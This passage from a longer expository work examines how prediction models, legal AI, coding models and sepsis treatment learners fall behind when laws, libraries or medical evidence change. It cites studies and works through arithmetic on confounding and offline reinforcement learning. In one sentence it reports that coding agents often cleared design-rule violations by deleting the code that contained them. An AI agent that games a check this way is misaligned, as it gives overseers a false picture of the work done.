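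Pretrial risk scores predict events rather than copy judges' decisions, so they are not imitation models. Their data still depend on whom police arrested and whom judges released. The records cannot show, for example, whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have come back to court.

Koepke and Robinson (2018), in *Danger Ahead*, use the term "zombie predictions" for forecasts that apply data from an old bail system to a reformed one. If a court starts texting people reminders of their court dates, a risk score based on older records will overstate the risk that they miss court, because those records cover only people who got no reminder. In a New York experiment they cite, the more informative text messages reduced missed court dates by 26%. With that reduction, a group's 40% risk would fall to about 30% (0.74 × 40), but the score would still be 40%.

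Developers released a revised version of Colorado's risk tool in October 2012, and a major bail reform became law there in May 2013. The table compares the tool's forecasts with what happened in two counties in 2014.

| Share of released defendants | Category 1 (lowest risk) | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 (highest risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a court date: forecast | 5% | 15% | 23% | 49% |
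| Denver | 5% | 14% | 16% | 23% |
| Mesa | 7% | 9% | 13% | 15% |
| New offence: forecast | 9% | 20% | 31% | 42% |
| Denver | 4% | 7% | 14% | 20% |
| Mesa | 11% | 21% | 25% | 28% |

The forecasts were far too high for the highest-risk group, the people a judge is most likely to keep in jail. The reform may not be the main reason, because the tool already fitted Denver poorly before the law changed. Its developers had expected 31% of defendants to fall into the top two categories, but in Denver about half did, even in 2012. Koepke and Robinson say only that the data suggest zombie predictions may have occurred.

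They do not object to prediction if courts use recent local data and keep comparing forecasts with results. But developers have a reason to include older records, because a larger sample reduces random error. New York City's Criminal Justice Agency planned a new tool based on records from 2009 to 2015, although the city's expanded supervised release programme started in March 2016.

Risk can also change without bail reform. Harvard University's *How social change brings bias to predictive models* describes a study of people who grew up in Chicago. The researchers trained models on those born between 1979 and 1988 to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied them to those born in the mid-1990s. The models overpredicted the younger group's probability of arrest by up to nearly 90%, so a person with a true probability of 20% could get a prediction of almost 38%.

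The older group grew up with high crime rates and the war on drugs, and the younger one with falling crime and different policing. The link between arrest and risk factors such as childhood poverty had also changed, so this was concept shift as well as a change in the mix of people. The models overpredicted for every racial group, which means a check for differences between groups could have missed much of the error. Updating the models would help, but updates can take years. Until 2020, New York predicted missed court dates with a tool from 2003 that it had never updated.

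### Would automated judges freeze the law?

In common-law countries such as the United States and England, a ruling can bind later courts, and judges develop the law as they decide cases. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, argues that building legal rules and procedures into software would make them harder to change. Judges keep learning, and new ones replace those who retire, while software stays the same until someone pays to update it. Its users also may not notice the choices built into it.

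Crootof doubts that keeping a human judge in charge would solve this. The judge would be there to correct the software in unusual cases, but when social values change, its results become unfair in ordinary cases too. A judge who has relied on the software for years may also have lost the habit of questioning it.

Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues (2024) make a similar case about language models in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors*. They expect any system trained on past legal material to be backward-looking, and so unable to help the law meet new needs. They also point out that faster courts would create and apply precedents faster, leaving less time to catch a bad one. Both papers are arguments about what could happen, and neither reports measurements from a court that has automated its judges.

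Courts want precedent to bind. A lower-court judge who follows last year's ruling is usually doing her job, whereas a doctor has no excuse for repeating last year's treatment if a trial has since shown it to be useless. Valvoda and colleagues accept that like cases should be treated alike and that software could make rulings more consistent. They describe a proposal to automate only the lower courts and leave appeals to human judges, who would continue to develop the law.

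Human courts have also become more rigid without any help from software. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *When Common Law Ages*, examined 3,976,542 US judicial opinions from 1800 to 2000. They measured how far each ruling broke with precedent by looking at how later cases cited it:

$$D=\frac{\text{later cases citing only the ruling}-\text{later cases citing it and its precedents}}{\text{all relevant later cases}}$$

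If judges cite a ruling without the older cases it relied on, the ruling has probably replaced them. On a measure of this, *Plessy v. Ferguson*, which upheld racial segregation in 1896, scores 0.03. *Brown v. Board of Education*, which struck it down in public schools in 1954, scores 0.33, compared with an average of about 0.1 that year. The average fell steeply in the nineteenth century and more slowly in the twentieth. One likely reason is the growth of case law. The number of cases grew with population to the power of 1.74, so when the population doubled, the number of cases rose to about 3.3 times what it had been.

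The index measures citation habits, so it can't show whether the law needed to change. But it does weaken the contrast between judges who adapt and software that doesn't. It also gives some support to the proposal for human appeal judges, because the US Supreme Court had several surges of disruptive rulings in the late twentieth century while the state supreme courts followed the general decline. However, appeal courts can only rule on the cases that reach them, so if people stopped appealing because the software's answer seemed certain, the judges would have fewer chances to change the law.

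Legislators can also change the law without judges. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) reports that Thailand's parliament has passed 1,031 Acts since 2002, 55% of which amended or repealed earlier ones. A new Act binds the courts from the day it takes effect, but a model trained on their earlier judgments will not follow it until someone retrains the model or gives it the new text.

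### Changed statutes and overruled cases

Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 156,650 decisions of Thai courts and found that 50.7% cite law that has since been amended or repealed, rising to 67.1% for the Supreme Court. Many amendments change only the wording, so these figures overstate how much of the record would mislead a model.

Old law also remains correct for old cases, so lawyers need the version that applied on the relevant date, unlike doctors, who nearly always want the latest guideline. In a case from 2014, a woman had died leaving no spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court refused because the law at the time did not list siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model that applies the current text would wrongly grant the sister's claim, though the same answer would be right for a similar death today.

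To measure the effect of reading the wrong version, the researchers gave 13 models the correct section of the law in either its old or its current wording. They graded the answers out of 10 with the Thai Bar Council's marking scheme. The current wording lowered scores by 0.45 points where the rule had changed, and made no difference where only the phrasing had changed. When the section had since been repealed, leaving nothing in current law to cite, scores fell by 0.79. These losses are small compared with the models' other errors, since the best of 33 models scored 7.78 out of 10 even with the right version available to search.

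Judges can withdraw a rule too, by overruling an earlier case. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests, notes that lawyers must check that a case is still "good law" before citing it. It included a simple version of this task, in which a model had to classify whether an excerpt overruled an earlier decision.

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, set a harder test with 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases. They gave five models the full text of each overruling opinion (median length 17,607 words) and asked which case or cases it had overruled. Naming only one of two overruled cases counted as wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly 73% of the time, GPT-5 71%, and the other three models between 1% and 33%.

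The team then named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier. GPT-5 correctly said yes in 75% of cases and wrongly said no in 55 of the 236. Gemini 2.5 Pro said yes in only 42%, mostly because it answered "unknown" 131 times. When the researchers swapped the cases and asked whether the older one had overruled the newer, both models said no every time.

GPT-5 did much better on recent law. It named the overruled case in 82% of opinions from 1954 onwards but in only 35% of those from before 1882, although there were only 17 of the older opinions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models were trained on too little nineteenth-century legal writing.

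The right answer to the test's yes-or-no question was always yes, so a model that called every precedent overruled would have scored 100%. All five models were also given the decisive opinion, so the results do not show how often a model would rely on an overruled case when answering from memory. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well read long opinions better. Lawyers have been able to check whether a case has been overruled since the nineteenth century, when *Shepard's Citations* began tracking how later rulings treated earlier ones. A legal assistant program could use the same kind of index.

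### Functions that programmers should no longer use

Programmers build on libraries, collections of ready-made functions that other people maintain. When maintainers find a better design, they often deprecate the old function, which means they advise against using it and plan to remove it later. In August 2019 the maintainers of PyTorch, a machine learning library, replaced `torch.gels` with `torch.lstsq`. In June 2021 they deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`. Code written before each change is still online, where developers of language models collect it for training.

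Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, tested seven models on 145 pairs of old and new functions from eight Python libraries. They cut off 28,125 real pieces of code just before a line that used one of these functions and asked the models to continue. According to a summary of the results by Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, the models used deprecated functions at rates of 25% to 38%. Wang, Huang and colleagues traced the problem to old code in the training data and to models having no information about deprecation when they write their answers.

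Human programmers are also slow to change. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which developers eventually upgraded only 22% of outdated uses. Wang and colleagues also found a simple repair for open models. As soon as the model wrote an old function's name, they replaced it with the new one and let the model write the rest of the line. This fixed more than 85% of the deprecated uses and requires only a list of old and new names, which library maintainers already publish. Other researchers have tried to change the model itself. *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* (2026) describes training that contrasts each deprecated function with its replacement, which reduced deprecated calls without harming the model's general coding ability.

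Ashik and colleagues tested 11 models on 270 library updates made after the models' training data ended. They gave each model a short note about each update and asked for an example that used the updated function. The models at least tried to follow the update in about 75% of the examples, but only 42.55% of those examples ran. Adding the function's full documentation raised the share that ran to 66.36%. Asking the models to reason about the update or check their own code added about another 11 percentage points. Among the examples that did not follow the update, 42.1% left the function out and 16.4% used the old version. Language models' answers about revised medical guidelines also contained more omissions than old advice.

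These were fairly small or old models, such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, and they wrote their code without running it. Newer coding agents can run a program, read the error message and try again.

### Agents that run the code

Luo, He and colleagues (*Update from Hell*, 2026) tested such agents on 203 real upgrades in which a new version of a library broke the program that used it. Each agent received the program as it was before the upgrade, an instruction to upgrade, and an hour to work. The upgraded program then had to pass tests the agent had not seen. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, completed 100 of the 203 upgrades (49.3%). Every agent failed on 65 of the upgrades.

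The researchers chose upgrades that had needed a person to repair the code, so the success rate for ordinary upgrades should be higher. They used newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, to classify the failures but did not test those models on the upgrades.

The agents learned about the changes mostly by inspecting the library's code and by running tests or builds. The best agent inspected the library in 151 of its 203 attempts and ran tests or builds in 169, but it consulted documentation or release notes in only 18. Its failures, like those of the other agents, often came from completing only part of the upgrade. In one case, a library had changed its ID numbers from one integer type to another. Two agents updated the code that called the library but left a helper function that converted the numbers back to the old type.

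Other changes produce no error message when old code is compiled. For example, code written for one database library still compiled after the library began to report an error when a sum exceeded the largest number it could store. Tests can also miss such changes. Luo and colleagues mention that in September 2026 an automated upgrade at Spotify passed the company's safety checks and then failed in use.

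Running code therefore does not guarantee a repair. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) found that agents ran tests 8.8 times per task on average, but the benefit was limited. More precise feedback can help a great deal. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents tried to repair violations of a program's design rules, with or without a list of where an outside checker had found them. The list raised the repair rate by 43 to 48 percentage points. However, agents often removed a violation by deleting the code that contained it, so counting violations alone could be misleading.

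### What a quick failure is worth

A little arithmetic shows why a failure signal matters so much. Suppose each attempt at a task is right with probability *p*, and a test catches a wrong attempt with probability *d*. The agent tries again whenever the test fails and stops when it passes. If the attempts are independent and the test never rejects a right answer, the chance that the final answer is right is

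$$P=\frac{p}{1-(1-p)\,d}$$

With *p* = 0.4 and no test, *P* is 40%. A test that catches half the errors raises it to 57%, and one that catches 90% raises it to 87%. Real agents gain less because they tend to repeat their mistakes. But each further attempt takes seconds or minutes of computing time, and failed attempts harm nobody outside the project.

In programming, the signal that a practice has changed depends on the old practice visibly failing. A deprecated function usually keeps working, perhaps with a warning, until the maintainers remove it. Until then, a model can go on suggesting it and every test will pass. After the removal, the same suggestion fails the first time anyone runs it with the new version. A guideline panel or a legislature cannot make an outdated practice fail in this way.

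In courts, evidence of a mistake arrives more slowly and is less complete. A defendant may miss a court date months after the judge's decision, and one wrongly kept in jail has no chance to prove the forecast wrong. With a legal rule, there may be no observable failure, only a growing belief that the rule is unjust. The Supreme Court took 58 years to go from *Plessy* to *Brown*. An applicant rejected by St George's in 1982 had no way to know that her surname had counted against her, and the program had been doing all the initial selection for about four years before the lecturers complained.

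The school could have quickly checked its own program by scoring each application, then rescoring it with only the name and place of birth changed, and again with only the sex changed. Any difference in the score would have counted as a failure. The same check works on a neural network whose formula nobody can read, and it needs no record of how applicants later did. But someone must decide beforehand that the scores should be equal, even if the panel would have graded the applications differently.

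## Training on outcomes as well as decisions

A medical school can decide without data that a surname should not affect an applicant's score, but judging how well a drug works requires knowing what happens to the patients who take it. Some researchers therefore want developers to train models on outcomes as well as on experts' decisions.

### The case for outcomes

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, imagine a model trained on the thoughts and expert answers of an earlier age. It might explain a physical problem by the spirits that live in things if its material came from 5,000 years ago, by God if it came from 1,000 years ago, and by Newton's mechanics if it came from 300 years ago. People got past each way of thinking by making predictions, running experiments and changing their principles when the results disagreed, steps that imitation alone does not include.

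Silver and Sutton also criticise rewarding a model for answers that human raters prefer. Raters usually judge advice before anyone has acted on it, so the model is not rewarded for a better strategy if they don't recognise it. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from the effects of an action, such as exam results for a tutoring program. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Their argument carries over to medicine more easily than the method does, because a failed treatment can kill a patient.

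Kaul and Khurshid make a narrower case about current medical AI. They compared developers' disclosures about the training data of 20 models and found that only four had trained on records linking treatments to patients' later outcomes. All four were small models of health-record events, the largest with one billion parameters. The language models had learned about treatment mainly from publications, guidelines and exam questions, though some had also trained on clinical notes. Among 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models, they also found only 16 reusable ones that checked treatment decisions against real outcomes.

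They also object to using guidelines as the standard of truth. One example is an 87-year-old woman with heart failure whose legs were swollen because of her heart drug, diltiazem. An earlier doctor had added the diuretic furosemide to treat the swelling, and it was lowering her potassium. Her physician stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, and she improved. OpenEvidence, following guidelines, recommended more furosemide. This is a single case, chosen to make the point, but guidelines rarely cover problems caused by earlier treatment.

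Agreement with clinicians is no better as a standard. GPT-4.1 grades the answers in HealthBench, a test of health conversations, and the test's developers reported that it agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other. Kaul and Khurshid examined the 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians each judged whether an answer was free of factual errors. All three agreed in 66.2% of them. Even if every unanimous verdict was right, the data are consistent with any accuracy for GPT-4.1 between 66.2% and 100%.

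### Copying the clinicians whose patients do best

A developer could still train a model to imitate experts but choose the experts by their results. A Stanford team tried this with hospital records from 2010 to 2013. For each of 1,822 clinicians, the researchers compared the number of patients who died within 30 days with the number expected. They identified 397 clinicians whose patients had unusually low mortality and 110 whose patients had unusually high mortality. They then trained order recommenders on the patients of each group and on patients drawn from all clinicians.

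| Source of the order list | Match with guidelines (AUC, six diagnoses) | Match with orders for patients who did better than expected (average AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 0.86–0.91 | 0.91 |
| Low-mortality clinicians | 0.79–0.84 | 0.87 |
| Hand-written order sets | 0.65–0.77 | 0.78 |

The recommender trained on all clinicians performed better, and sample size is a likely reason. After matching similar patients, the team had 5,230 for that recommender and 1,046 for the one trained on low-mortality clinicians. An order that 1% of patients need would appear about 52 times in the larger set and 10 times in the smaller. Random error in an estimated frequency shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, so it was about √5 = 2.2 times as large in the smaller set. The low-mortality clinicians may have had better habits, but their recommender estimated those habits less precisely.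 Training both recommenders on 1,046 patients would have separated the effect of sample size from the effect of the clinicians' habits.

One column compares the lists with guidelines and the other compares them with what clinicians ordered for patients who happened to do well, so neither measures benefit to patients. If the low-mortality group had been using a better treatment that no guideline yet recommended, their list would have scored lower for it. The group is also hard to identify, since a hospital patient usually sees many clinicians and a death rate based on a few dozen patients depends partly on luck. Even a perfect selection would only find the best practice of 2010 to 2013.

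### How a useful drug can look harmful

Training directly on outcomes avoids choosing experts but brings back the difficulty that individual doctors have when they try to learn from their own patients. Suppose a hospital treats 100 severe and 100 mild cases of a disease. Doctors give a drug to 80 of the severe patients and 20 of the mild ones. It works in both groups:

| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
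|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 24 of 80 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Mild cases | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All cases | 25 of 100 (25%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

A model that used only the bottom row would estimate that the drug raises the death rate by 9 percentage points. Most of the treated patients were severe cases, and 34 of the 100 would have died without the drug. The drug therefore lowered their death rate by 9 points, from 34% to 25%. Their rate was still 9 points above the untreated patients' 16% because their risk was 18 points higher to begin with. Epidemiologists call this confounding by severity.

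The remedy is easy in this example, because the model can compare patients whose illness is equally severe. It is harder with real records. A doctor may give a drug because a patient looks grey or is quickly getting worse, and the database may record neither fact. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) describes such a problem with vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure. Patients who started it when they already needed high doses of norepinephrine, another such drug, died more often. Rimawi attributes this to how sick they were at that point, not to the exact timing of vasopressin.

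Models trained on outcomes can also rely on the decisions they were supposed to improve on. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* reports models that used only demographic data, admission details and first-day charges from 42.9 million admissions. They predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, close to that of models that used full medical records. A charge for an urgent scan shows that a clinician was worried, so predictions based on such charges can become less accurate when clinicians change how they order tests.

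### Weighting past patients

Suppose the hospital wants to know how many patients would die if everyone got the drug. Importance weighting estimates this by counting some past patients more than others. Doctors gave the drug to 80% of severe patients, so each treated severe patient counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times. They gave it to 20% of mild patients, so each treated mild patient counts 1/0.2 = 5 times. The 80 treated severe patients then represent 100 people with 30 deaths, and the 20 treated mild patients represent 100 people with 5 deaths. The estimate is 35 deaths among 200 patients, or 17.5%. The same calculation for the untreated patients gives 25%, so the estimated benefit matches the drug's true benefit of 7.5 percentage points.

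In general, let μ(*a* | *x*) be the probability that past doctors chose action *a* for case *x*, and π(*a* | *x*) the probability under the new policy. Each past case then gets the weight

$$w=\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)}$$

The formula fails when μ is zero. If doctors had never given the drug to a mild patient, the records would contain no outcome to reweight, however many mild patients they covered. Assuming that the drug helps mild patients as much as severe ones would go beyond the data, and a toxic drug might well help the sickest patients and harm the rest. If doctors had given the drug to only one of 100 mild patients, that patient would count 100 times, and the estimated death rate for mild cases would be either 0% or 100%.

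So a model trained on outcome data is still limited by past practice. Even if the Australian and New Zealand units that never practised tight glucose control had recorded every death perfectly, a model trained on their records could not have learned whether tight control was dangerous.

### Learning a series of treatments

Sepsis has become the standard test case for learning treatment from outcomes. Intensive care doctors adjust a septic patient's fluids and blood-pressure drugs every few hours, and each choice affects the next. Researchers usually apply offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of records which treatments lead to higher rewards, without trying any on patients.

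The developer first cuts each hospital stay into intervals. For each interval the data contain the patient's state *s* (blood pressure, test results and so on), the treatment *a*, a reward *r* and the next state *s′*. The program then estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect after giving treatment *a* in state *s*. In a common method, it adjusts its estimates until they satisfy

$$Q(s,a)\approx \text{average of}\;\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

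where γ, just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. This passes information backwards, so a death on day five lowers the value of the choices that led to it. Finally, the program recommends the treatment with the highest *Q* in each state.

The maximum in the formula favours treatments whose values are overestimated by chance. Suppose ten rarely used treatments each have a true death rate of 20%, and each was given to two patients in a given state. For any one treatment, the chance that both patients survived is 0.8² = 64%. At least one of the ten will almost certainly have a perfect record, and the program will rank it above a common treatment with a death rate of 18% in a thousand patients. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) cites a 2019 critique by Jeter and colleagues that raised this concern for the sickest patients. Many of these patients die whatever doctors do, which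 makes common treatments look bad, so a rare treatment with a high but noisy value can be ranked highest.

If no patient in the records received an action, a program can give that action an arbitrarily high value because no data contradict it, as *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) points out. In a video game, the program would try the action and correct the error. Offline methods, which learn only from existing records, instead forbid or penalise actions that are rare in those records. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) uses one such method and says that a program must not assign values to actions missing from the data. This is sensible for safety, but it keeps the program within the range of what past doctors did.

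Checking the finished policy on old records is also harder for a series of decisions, because the weights multiply:

$$w=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Suppose a new policy always picks one treatment, and past doctors picked the same one 80% of the time. Over two days of four-hour intervals there are 12 decisions, so only 0.8¹² = 6.9% of patients would have received that treatment every time. An estimate of the policy's outcomes from these records would count each of those patients about 15 times and ignore the other 93%. Fewer patients can be used to judge a policy that departs further from past practice.

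### The AI Clinician and its critics

The best-known sepsis system is the AI Clinician of 2018. It sorted patients into 750 states and chose among 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs, which made 18,750 pairs of state and treatment to evaluate (*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 2023). Its developers reported that its choices were on average better than the doctors'. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) describes the method in more detail for other researchers.

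Critics questioned how this approach was evaluated more than the idea itself. In 2019 Gottesman and colleagues listed seven pitfalls in testing reinforcement learning on health records, including badly chosen evaluation methods and too little attention to confounding. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) described a different problem. Doctors will trust a recommendation only if it is close enough to their own practice to seem safe, but it has to differ from that practice to improve care.

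Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, applied the AI Clinician's method to records from 3,608 patients in California to learn when to add vasopressin for patients already on norepinephrine. They tested the resulting rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals. Under the rule, 87% of these patients would have received vasopressin, whereas 31% actually did. When doctors' decisions matched the rule, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

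The result is fragile, because it lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour intervals or gave the parts of the reward equal weight. They estimate that an unrecorded factor could account for the result if it raised both the likelihood of following the rule and the risk of death by a little over 45%. Closer monitoring by doctors who also start vasopressin early might be enough. The Bottom Line's review, *OVISS*, notes that the learning method did not penalise actions that doctors had never taken in a given state. It adds that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths, though those trials did not test this rule. Kalimouttou and colleagues want randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

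*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how such a gain can arise and then disappear. The study used records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea to learn which drugs to give to prevent further clots. The main reward was based on disability three months later. Rhee suspected that this score mostly reflected the stroke's severity, so he predicted each patient's disability from facts known before treatment and used only the difference between the actual and predicted scores as the reward.

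| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard score, mainly disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| Same, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability compared with prediction | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Disability and early deterioration, both compared with prediction | +0.0025 | 0.291 |

The second row would have looked convincing in many papers. It passed a standard check for unrecorded confounders by a wide margin, because that check does not cover severity that enters through the reward. Rhee estimates that the correction also removes up to 27% of any real treatment effect, which is too little to account for a fall from 0.0101 to 0.0025. The study found no reliable sign that the program would choose better than the doctors, though this does not prove that the doctors were choosing as well as possible.

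In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (November 2026), Pei, Bo and colleagues trained a language model on clinicians' decisions to give a probability to each of 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. The system draws several candidates from these probabilities, and a second model, trained on outcomes, picks the one it rates highest. On patients whose data was not used in training, the system's estimated value was 0.214 higher than the clinicians' on the study's own reward scale (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300).

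The number of candidates, *N*, controls how far the system can depart from practice. It can only choose a treatment that it has drawn at least once, and for a treatment with probability *p* the chance of that is

$$1-(1-p)^N\le Np$$

If clinicians gave a treatment to one patient in 1,000 and the system drew eight candidates, it would choose that treatment at most 0.8% of the time, however well the outcome model rated it. Such a system can shift practice towards the better of the familiar options, but it would adopt a new drug very slowly. The estimate of 0.214 also comes from old records. According to *Learning from the Unseen* (2026), late charting and documentation mistakes can make the recorded treatment differ from what the patient received, which makes standard offline methods unreliable.

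### Where the missing evidence can come from

A randomised trial provides data that the records lack. If a coin toss decides who gets the drug, μ is one half for every patient, severe or mild, so no weight exceeds 2. Researchers can also include a treatment that no doctor has used in ordinary care.

Trials are expensive because many useful effects are small. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and 80% power), each group needs roughly

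$$n\approx\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

patients, where *p* is the average death rate and δ the difference to detect. The drug in the example above, which would cut deaths from 25% to 17.5% in an even mix of cases, needs about 480 patients per group. A drug that cut deaths from 40% to 38% would need about 9,500. Kaul and Khurshid add that strict entry rules can make trial patients unlike ordinary ones, and that a trial measures an average effect, which may not hold for a particular patient.

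Hospitals can lower the cost of trials by running them within routine care. In Britain's RECOVERY trial, which began in March 2020, ordinary hospitals randomised Covid patients and collected only a little extra data. By June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator.

Ordering software could do something similar for two treatments that are both in accepted use, by randomly listing A first for half of patients and B first for the other half. Doctors would remain free to choose either, so the comparison would rely on some of them following the order on the screen, a tendency that also helps keep superseded practice in use. If the order changes the choice for a share *c* of patients, the outcomes of the two halves differ by *c* times the true difference between the treatments. The trial then needs 1/*c*² times as many patients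 as it would if the order always determined the choice, or four times as many if *c* is one half. A large hospital network could provide that many, since every eligible patient would count.

A model that reads new trial results can use them without waiting for clinicians to change their orders. Kaul and Khurshid give a small demonstration using the case of a 28-year-old woman who had been in hospital nine times in a year with pancreatitis. She carried a variant in the cystic fibrosis gene, so her doctors gave her ivacaftor, a drug for that disease, and it cured her pancreatitis. Given the drug's official label as the source of truth, Gemini models accepted "ineffective" as the right answer. With the published case report attached, Gemini changed its answer to "effective, with low certainty". It still answered "ineffective" for an invented patient whose pancreatitis came from alcohol, so it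 had not simply copied the report's conclusion.

A model that reads new research is limited by the quality of that research, and a single case report is weak evidence. The model also has to judge which results should change practice, and models often apply only part of a guideline even when the right one is in the prompt. Kaul and Khurshid suggest testing that judgement by training models on patient records and having them predict the results of completed trials. For example, a developer could train a model on intensive care records up to 2008 and see whether it predicted that tight glucose control would increase deaths in the NICE-SUGAR trial. The same cut-off date would have to apply to any text in the model's training, so that it hadn't already seen the result. If the model did well on many past trials, doctors would have some reason to trust its predictions about treatments that are common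 but untested.

### Ethics, delay and the choice of measure

Doctors may randomise patients only when there is real uncertainty about which treatment is better, and normally only with consent. This rules out the free experimentation that made AlphaProof successful. Kaul and Khurshid expect ethical and logistical difficulties if AI systems take part in new experiments, which is partly why they propose predicting the results of old ones. Evidence also becomes scarcer once a treatment has won its trial, because doctors then give it to everyone who can take it and the records stop showing what happens without it. If bacteria later become resistant or patients change, the treatment may slowly lose its advantage, with no untreated group to reveal the decline.

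Outcomes also take time to observe. A hospital knows five-year survival only for patients who began treatment at least five years ago. Even in advanced bladder cancer, which kills quickly, the result of the sacituzumab govitecan trial came more than a year after the last patients enrolled. The wait is far longer for statins or cancer screening. A model trained on outcomes can therefore be further behind current practice than one trained on decisions, at least for new treatments.

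Developers can shorten the wait for outcomes by rewarding an earlier sign, such as a smaller tumour or a better blood test. In intensive care, tight control brought glucose into the normal range within hours. A program rewarded for normal glucose would therefore have learned to recommend tight control, and its reward would have stayed the same after the NICE-SUGAR trial found that tight control increased deaths. Silver and Sutton give the example of a health assistant rewarded according to signals such as resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and they propose using feedback from users to correct a badly chosen measure. That could work for tiredness or pain, which people can report, but not for a statin, because patients cannot tell whether it has prevented a heart attack.

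A reward that penalizes death can still give a death the same score as a recovery. The vasopressin program gained 1 point for every hour a patient survived and lost 20 points for a death, with smaller bonuses for better test results. The Bottom Line worked out that, leaving the bonuses aside, a patient who recovers enough to leave intensive care after 24 hours scores 24 points, the same as a patient who dies there after 44 hours.
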